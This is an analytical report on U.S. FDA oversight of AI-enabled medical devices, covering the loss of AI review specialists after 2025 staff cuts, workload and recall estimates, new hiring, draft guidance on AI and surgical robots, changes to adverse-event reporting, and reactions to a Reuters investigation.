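Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation, told Reuters that the FDA's traditional approach is "not up to the task" of making sure AI devices work safely and well. Companies have long presented new devices as updates of older ones, a practice he thinks AI makes more uncertain. In his view, the system relies on manufacturers to do a good job, and it is unclear whether the FDA's own checks provide meaningful protection.

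Andrew Nixon, the HHS spokesperson, replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI-enabled devices as to any other product, and that patient safety is its highest priority. This doesn't address Everhart's main objection that the usual standards don't suit AI, because the FDA could apply them consistently and still miss problems they were not designed to find.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, while developers expect to keep changing AI devices. In 2024, the GAO recommended that the FDA identify any new legal powers it needs to oversee AI devices. Others argue that the FDA's current powers are adequate and flexible enough. The FDA can exempt some types of moderate-risk device from 510(k) review, and several types of AI radiology software had been under consideration for exemption.

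Everhart's criticism is most convincing about what happens after launch. Even a large clinical trial before clearance would not show that a program became less accurate years later, after a hospital bought different scanners. The case for requiring patient trials before every clearance is weaker. Trials would catch some faults, but they would also delay useful products and safety improvements, and research on recalls gives little sign that AI devices are unusually prone to failure overall.

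### The loss of AI specialists

Around 2022, the FDA began hiring more scientists who specialized in AI. Many joined its Division of Imaging, Diagnostics and Software Reliability, which had about 40 people by early 2025. The scientists tried to "break" the AI in new devices by testing it in various clinical situations, and checked whether its performance declined over time. They also advised senior regulators, some of whom had "no idea how these technologies work", according to one former employee.

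In early 2025, the Trump administration cut the team as part of the cost-cutting campaign led by Elon Musk. Five current and former FDA scientists described the effects to Reuters:

| Unit | Staff before the cuts | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Division of Imaging, Diagnostics and Software Reliability | About 40 | About 15 |
| Digital Health Center of Excellence, which wrote policy on AI devices | About 30 | About a third |

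Together, the two units lost about 25 of 70 people. The losses in the imaging division included layoffs and people who chose to leave. Two former employees said the workload had nearly doubled for some device reviewers.

That claim is plausible. If 25 people took over the work of 40, each would have 60% more to do. The device center also received about 5% more submissions in 2025 than in 2024. If the division's work grew at the same rate, the increase per person would be 68%. Some people's workloads could easily double if the work were shared unevenly.

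Other evidence supports the general account of a staff shortage. The FDA as a whole lost about 21% of its workforce, more than 4,400 people, between September 2024 and January 2026, according to federal personnel data that MedTech Dive cites. The device center left its staff total out of its 2025 annual report.

### Whether the cuts led to missed defects

A former reviewer told Reuters that "things are more likely to be missed" without enough resources. This is reasonable, but Reuters does not quote any of the five scientists describing a specific defect that the FDA missed because of the cuts. The group was also small and may have been more critical than other staff. They know the work well enough to describe how reviews changed, but counting missed defects would require evidence about the devices themselves.

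The FDA cleared the last of the products in the Reuters article, the second version of Sonio Detect, in April 2024, before the cuts. A lack of staff could have affected how the FDA handled later reports, such as the Sonio complaint from June 2025, but there is no public evidence that it did.

The FDA's device center says it is on track to meet its review deadlines, and it authorized 124 novel devices in 2025, up from 120 in 2024. Neither measure shows whether reviewers were as thorough as before. Lawyers for device companies told MedTech Dive that the FDA now sends less detailed feedback and sometimes changes its position partway through a review. The FDA advised one company on how to analyze its AI's performance, then changed its expectations a year later.

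After staff losses, new reviewers in some cases took a more conservative position than the people they replaced. Inexperienced staff may therefore delay a safe product as well as miss a fault in a dangerous one.

Recalls could eventually provide better evidence, but a modest change would be hard to detect. If 3.4% of AI devices are recalled within a year, as in the earlier research, that would be about 11 of the 331 authorized in 2025. A 50% increase would raise that to about 17, but there would be about a 7% chance of at least 17 even if the underlying risk had not changed. Some of the 331 were also authorized before the cuts.

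### Hiring since the article

HHS told Reuters it was trying to increase its capacity to review AI devices. It later told MedTech Dive that the FDA was hiring more than 1,000 reviewers, inspectors and investigators, but did not give a figure for the device center. On 25 March 2026, the government's jobs website listed 13 FDA vacancies.

By October, Michelle Tarver, the device center's director, was describing a "recruiting tear", according to *Tarver*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). The center has also advertised on USAJOBS for a specialist to lead policy on digital health and AI. There are no public figures on how many of the lost AI scientists it has replaced.

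New staff will need time to replace the lost expertise. A former device center official told MedTech Dive that reviewers take two to three years to train, so people hired in October 2026 may not be fully trained until late 2028 or 2029. An October edition of RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that some current staff feared a new performance assessment could lead to more layoffs.

The FDA's leadership has also changed repeatedly. Marty Makary was commissioner in March 2026, and Kyle Diamantas was acting commissioner in August. At the end of November, HHS announced that Sara Brenner would return as acting commissioner, according to RAPS's *Sara Brenner to return as acting FDA Commissioner*. Tarver has been in charge of devices throughout.

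### New guidance on AI and surgical robots

The FDA's main guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use is still a draft. The agency published the draft in January 2025 and made finishing it a priority for the year starting in October 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The guidance also covers what companies should include in their applications. The FDA's device center issued 21 guidance documents in 2025, down from 38 in 2024.

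In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. The paper suggested assessing them somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, with standard tests followed by confirmation in clinical use, and set out ways to monitor them after launch. It received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The FDA plans to draft guidance on these devices. The devices in the Reuters article use a different kind of AI, so this work would help with them only if the FDA applied similar monitoring beyond generative AI.

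The FDA released draft guidance on surgical robots in September. The 50-page document covers software, clinical data, training, how accurately a robot controls its instruments, and delays between a surgeon's command and the robot's movement (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). The agency also scheduled a workshop for 2 and 3 December on robots that work autonomously or under remote control.

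This guidance probably wouldn't apply to TruDi, which shows a surgeon where an instrument is but doesn't move it. It also concerns applications to sell new robots, so it would not change how the FDA investigates an injury or require a company to reapply for a product already on the market.

### Changes to adverse-event reporting

The move from MAUDE to the FDA's new Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) is the largest change to the records since the Reuters article. The FDA said AEMS would publish reports in real time, which could reveal a cluster of complaints earlier than MAUDE's monthly updates did. But faster publication doesn't make the reports more complete, and the FDA does not appear to have announced a field for AI.

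The Capitol Forum published *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) on August 18, so MAUDE was apparently still in use that month, after its planned replacement in May. It is unclear whether the FDA has since finished replacing it.

A single MAUDE search returns at most 500 records, according to *A Medical Device Manufacturer's First Introduction* (Boldrick and Fitzgerald, 2026). Anyone using the search page to reproduce Reuters' count of 1,401 would therefore have to combine several searches.

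A new database also can't supply information that companies leave out. In the *BMJ* study of summary reports that Kenner describes, 57% of the reports identified no problem with the device or its use. The FDA never made public the exemptions that allow summary reports.

The American Hospital Association urged the FDA to adapt adverse-event reporting to problems with AI such as bias, false output and declining accuracy, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. This would be more useful for finding AI errors than faster publication of reports, provided that hospitals had the data to recognize those errors.

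### Responses to the Reuters article

Congress does not appear to have responded publicly to the article with a letter, hearing or bill. In November 2025, it had already ordered the FDA to report within 90 days on whether the agency needed new powers to monitor AI devices after launch. The order came with the agency's funding for fiscal year 2026. It is unclear whether the FDA delivered the report.

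A Senate hearing on 5 March 2026 examined AI in patients' health records, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senators Press HHS Tech Official on AI Use in Health Records* (2026). Senators from both parties showed interest in overseeing medical AI, but the hearing was not about medical devices.

The FDA is not known to have responded publicly to the article beyond the HHS comments in it. The agency's later work on AI guidance and adverse-event reporting covers some of the same problems, but there is no evidence that the article prompted it. For instance, the AI guidance that the agency plans to finish had already been in draft for a year when Reuters published its findings.

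No professional society is known to have responded to the article either, though one may have done so in a message to members. The American Medical Association says it has called for risk-based oversight of generative AI, but not in reply to Reuters. In the trade press, Paone (2026) called the report "alarming" in *ICYMI*, a short item for managers of surgical departments, and suggested that it would add to negative public views of AI.
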